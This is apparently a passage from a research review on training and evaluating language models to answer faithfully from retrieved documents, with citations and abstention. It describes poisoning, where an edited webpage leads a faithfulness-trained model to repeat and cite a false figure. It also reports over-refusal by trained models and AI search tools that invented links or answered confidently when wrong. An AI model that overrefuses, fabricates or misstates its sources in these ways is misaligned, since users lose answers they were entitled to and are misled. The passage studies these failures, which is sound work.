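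Which model a user would prefer depends on how bad an unsupported answer is for them. Choosing GPT-4 brings 355 more answers to answerable questions and 855 more to unanswerable ones. If a supported answer gains the user 1 point and an unsupported one loses *c* points, GPT-4 is the better choice when 855*c* is less than 355, which means *c* is below about 0.42. A researcher looking for leads, who will check every citation anyway, might set *c* that low, while a pharmacist checking a dose would set it much higher. But GPT-4's 952 answers to unanswerable questions aren't all false, since some will be correct from what it learned in training, and many people would give up on a tool that refuses five questions out of six.

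The other trained models were cautious too. Eight of the nine answered fewer than 31% of the questions, and LLaMA-3.2-3b answered only 7%. Training lowered F1_AC for seven models, and the two exceptions were the ones that had refused almost every question when prompted.

Imitation training raised GPT-4o's Trust-Score by 2 to 21 points on the familiar datasets, but by only 0.3 points on ExpertQA. Its refusals and citations improved there, while its correctness score fell by almost 14 points.

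ExpertQA also changes only the questions. The model still gets five numbered passages and must either cite them or apologize. Changes to the task itself hurt performance more in the experiments described earlier. One Trust-Align model refused most of the HotpotQA questions it could have answered, and another apologized when asked to classify a short biography.

### False documents

The DPO loss has no term for truth. If the better answer in every pair is the one that matches the passage, the model learns to repeat passages, whether or not they are true. It can learn to tell good passages from bad ones only if the choice of the better answer depends on whether the passage is good.

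Bi and colleagues trained models on deliberately altered passages, a method called Context-DPO, and measured how often each model still gave the true answer when a passage contained a false one. On single-fact questions, training lowered this rate from 44.3% to 12.7% for Llama-3-8B, from 43.3% to 11.6% for Qwen2-7B and from 40.5% to 11.0% for Mistral-7B. The models had learned to follow the passage over what they knew, and they probably hadn't forgotten the facts, since their scores on a test without passages barely changed.

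Bi and colleagues considered this a success because they wanted models to accept new information that contradicts their memory. The same results would be a failure if someone had planted the passages. This also applies to the repeated DPO training in *REFO*, which made Llama-3-8B follow altered passages more often.

If someone edits the town's website to say, falsely, that the Harrow Point lighthouse is 43 metres tall, a model trained to answer faithfully from retrieved documents is more likely to repeat the figure, and it can cite the edited page correctly. An entailment model would not flag the answer, because the page supports it.

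Trust-Align seems to carry less of this risk. In *REFO*'s test on NQ-Swap, it barely changed how often models followed altered passages. This may be partly because its labels can make the apology the better answer when the passages contradict the reference answer, as in the Virginia state parks example. That is a flaw if the aim is faithfulness, but it might also teach a model to rely less on passages that disagree with its memory. This would help only with facts the model already knows, which are the ones it least needs documents for.

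Training a model to judge its sources directly, as RPO does, has helped only modestly when every passage was wrong.

### Incomplete evidence

More often, the documents contain part of an answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this using a definition of sufficient context that doesn't depend on a reference answer. A context is sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

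One of their examples is the question of which country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient.

A sufficient context can be wrong. The misprinted leaflet is sufficient for the question about the lighthouse's height. The outdated passages are also sufficient for the question about Virginia's state parks, although Trust-Align's procedure would label that question unanswerable.

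Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult examples by hand, according to whether the context was sufficient to answer the question, and tested several ways of labelling them automatically. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. TRUE agreed 83% of the time, even though it was given the reference answer, and it identified only 73% of the contexts that people judged sufficient. Trust-Align used TRUE to decide which inputs should get an apology, so it probably assigned apologies to some questions that could be answered from the passages. This may help explain why the trained models refuse so much. The 115 examples were meant to be hard, though, so TRUE's error rate on ordinary questions could be lower.

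Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B on time-sensitive questions and on questions that require several facts. Adding documents made the three larger models abstain less often. Abstention fell from 84% to 52% for Claude, from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 19% for Gemini. The researchers suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident.

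*MuninAI* found the opposite with newer Qwen models, which abstained far more often when given abstracts. The prompts, questions and models all differed, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the effect. An operator can't assume that adding documents will make a model abstain more often or less often.

Models also gave correct answers to 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some were facts the model already knew. In other cases the model combined the context with its own knowledge. For example, one question is about the role that an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses, but the model has to remember the sitcom role. A model that refused whenever the context was insufficient, as Song and colleagues' rule requires, would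 lose all these correct answers.

Joren and colleagues' own remedy leaves the answering model unchanged. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) estimates the risk of a wrong answer from two signals:

- whether a separate rating model judges the context to be sufficient
- how likely the answering model thinks it is to be right.

The system abstains if the risk is above a threshold. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, the extra signal raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA by more than 10 points for Gemma at the strictest thresholds, and by more than 5 points for Gemini when it answered about 70% of the questions. The signal did not help Gemma on Musique, another set of multi-step questions, which Gemma usually got wrong anyway.

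This approach works with closed models, and the operator can adjust the threshold for each use. A pharmacy could set it low so that the system abstains more often, and a public help page could set it high. Trust-Align trains one level of caution into the weights, which is awkward when a new set of questions needs a different level.

Joren and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 3 on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. The fine-tuned versions often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. The researchers trained on ordinary question-answer examples, not on pairs of better and worse answers, so the result is weak evidence about preference training. It does show that adding refusals to a training set doesn't reliably teach a model when to refuse.

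### Are newer models better at staying with a document?

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark has results for models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, though it measures something different from Trust-Score. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) describes the benchmark's second version. People wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, in areas such as finance, medicine and law, and the instructions tell the model to use only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether the document supports every claim in the response, and one unsupported claim fails even a long response.

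A vague answer could pass this check, so the judges also disqualify responses that don't address the request. For example, if the user asks why a company's revenue fell, the answer that the company "faced challenges" scores zero, even if the document supports it.

These are some of the scores from December 2025, beside the same models' scores for answering difficult factual questions from memory:

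| | Grounding (%) | Memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Knowing more facts doesn't make a model better grounded. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on recalling facts but 5 points lower on staying faithful to a document. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, matched Gemini 3 Pro on grounding but scored far lower on recall. The reasoning model o3 did worse than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers. The benefit of reasoning that Sim and colleagues found on ALCE's questions may therefore not extend to long documents.

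By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding leaderboard with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). That is only 2 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. Much stronger models have appeared since, so 76% is not necessarily the limit.

The judges also make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, which people had rated as 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly flagged 33 of the ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 42 of the grounded ones. GPT-5 correctly flagged 46 and wrongly flagged 69. On average, the two judges passed about 70% of the responses, while people passed 79%. Real grounding rates may therefore be several points higher than the leaderboard's, and small gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

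These scores have two other limits as evidence about training and prompting. People wrote every request so that its document could answer it, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model refuses when the document lacks the answer. The companies that made these models have also already trained them extensively, probably including preference training on grounded answers. A high score for a current model with a plain instruction therefore doesn't show that prompting works better than training, though it does mean that the customer may not need to train the model further.

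### When the search goes wrong

In all these tests, the model received documents that someone else had chosen. In a complete product, a wrong answer can come from the search or from the model that reads the results, and faithfulness training can't recover a document that the search missed.

An experiment by the company Seekr separates the two faults unusually well. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports that Seekr asked Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Statements from different years look alike, as contract revisions and quarterly reports often do. These are the percentages of correct answers:

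| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Whatever a search of all the statements found | 37.1 | 30.4 |

The first row measures how well the models read. The drop in the second row is a generation fault, since the right statement was there and the model used another. It amounts to only eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen, so its exact size is uncertain. The much larger drop in the third row came mostly from the search picking the wrong record. (The third row covers only the questions that the models answered, so it isn't strictly comparable.)

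Training on citations might not even help with the generation fault. If the user wants the 2022 figure but the model gives and cites the one in the 2021 statement, the citation still supports the figure. An entailment model would detect the mistake only if the answer included the year.

Audits of commercial search tools usually can't separate the faults this way, because the auditor sees only the final answer. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of Grok, for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025). The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from each, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original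 article in the first three results.

When the tools couldn't find the article, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. Paid versions gave more confidently incorrect answers than free ones. Several tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal with the publisher didn't guarantee an accurate citation.

Some of these failures probably began with the search, particularly since some publishers blocked the tools' crawlers. But answering despite a failed search and inventing links are the model's errors, and training it to refuse and to cite might reduce them. The products have changed a great deal since March 2025, so the audit is more useful as a baseline than as a description of current tools.

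Cheng and colleagues offer a somewhat newer comparison, although they tested models rather than finished products. Every model used the same search engine, so the differences come from how it wrote its queries and what it did with the results. The questions were chosen to be hard to answer without a search. These are the percentages for four of the models:

| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
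| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4 | 13.0 | 24.6 |

Claude 4.5 Opus declined to answer more often than Gemini 3 Pro, so it gave fewer correct answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. This trade-off is similar to the one between the trained LLaMA-3-8b and GPT-4 on ExpertQA, but smaller.

### A small trained searcher and larger untrained ones

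Training can also improve the search. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AttriCite*, trained a model on a task much like the Tow Center's. The model gets a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed and has to find the cited paper in an index. It can take up to five actions, such as running a search or inspecting a result.

They used GRPO rather than preference pairs. Qwen3-4B made eight attempts at each of 350 training passages and earned 1 point if it chose the right paper and 0 otherwise. The test consisted of 299 passages from papers published in 2025, and none of the papers it had to find had been a target in the training data. These are averages over three runs:

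| | Correct paper (%) |
|---|---|
| One fixed search, taking the top result | 35.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.72 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained (AttriCite) | 59.75 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.02 |

Training added about 10 points, with a likely range of 6 to 14. Better searching alone would have accounted for about 8 of those points. The right paper appeared in the results 68.1% of the time after training, up from 58.6%. When it appeared, the model chose it 87.7% of the time, up from 84.2%.

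The skill also carried over to a new field. Although all the training passages came from computer science, the trained model scored 54.1% on 143 biomedical passages, compared with 42.9% for the original. This skill transferred better than Trust-Align's did on HotpotQA, perhaps because the task stayed the same and didn't involve refusals, which a model can overuse.

Gemma 4 31B, with nearly eight times as many parameters, still beat the trained model by 12 points without training on the task. But gpt-oss-20b did no better than the untrained Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't fully explain Gemma's lead. An operator who can run Gemma would do better to start with it. The trained small model makes sense for someone who needs to limit computing costs or use modest hardware. Choi and colleagues didn't train Gemma, but it might have improved too, as Llama 70B did when Shen and colleagues trained it to cite.

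The test measures little of what faithful answering means in the strict sense. It rewards finding the paper that the original author cited, even though that paper may not support the passage, and it counts other suitable papers as wrong. Choi and colleagues also didn't compare GRPO with imitation of successful searches. Imitation produced most of the gain in Song and colleagues' experiments, so it might have produced much of the gain here too.
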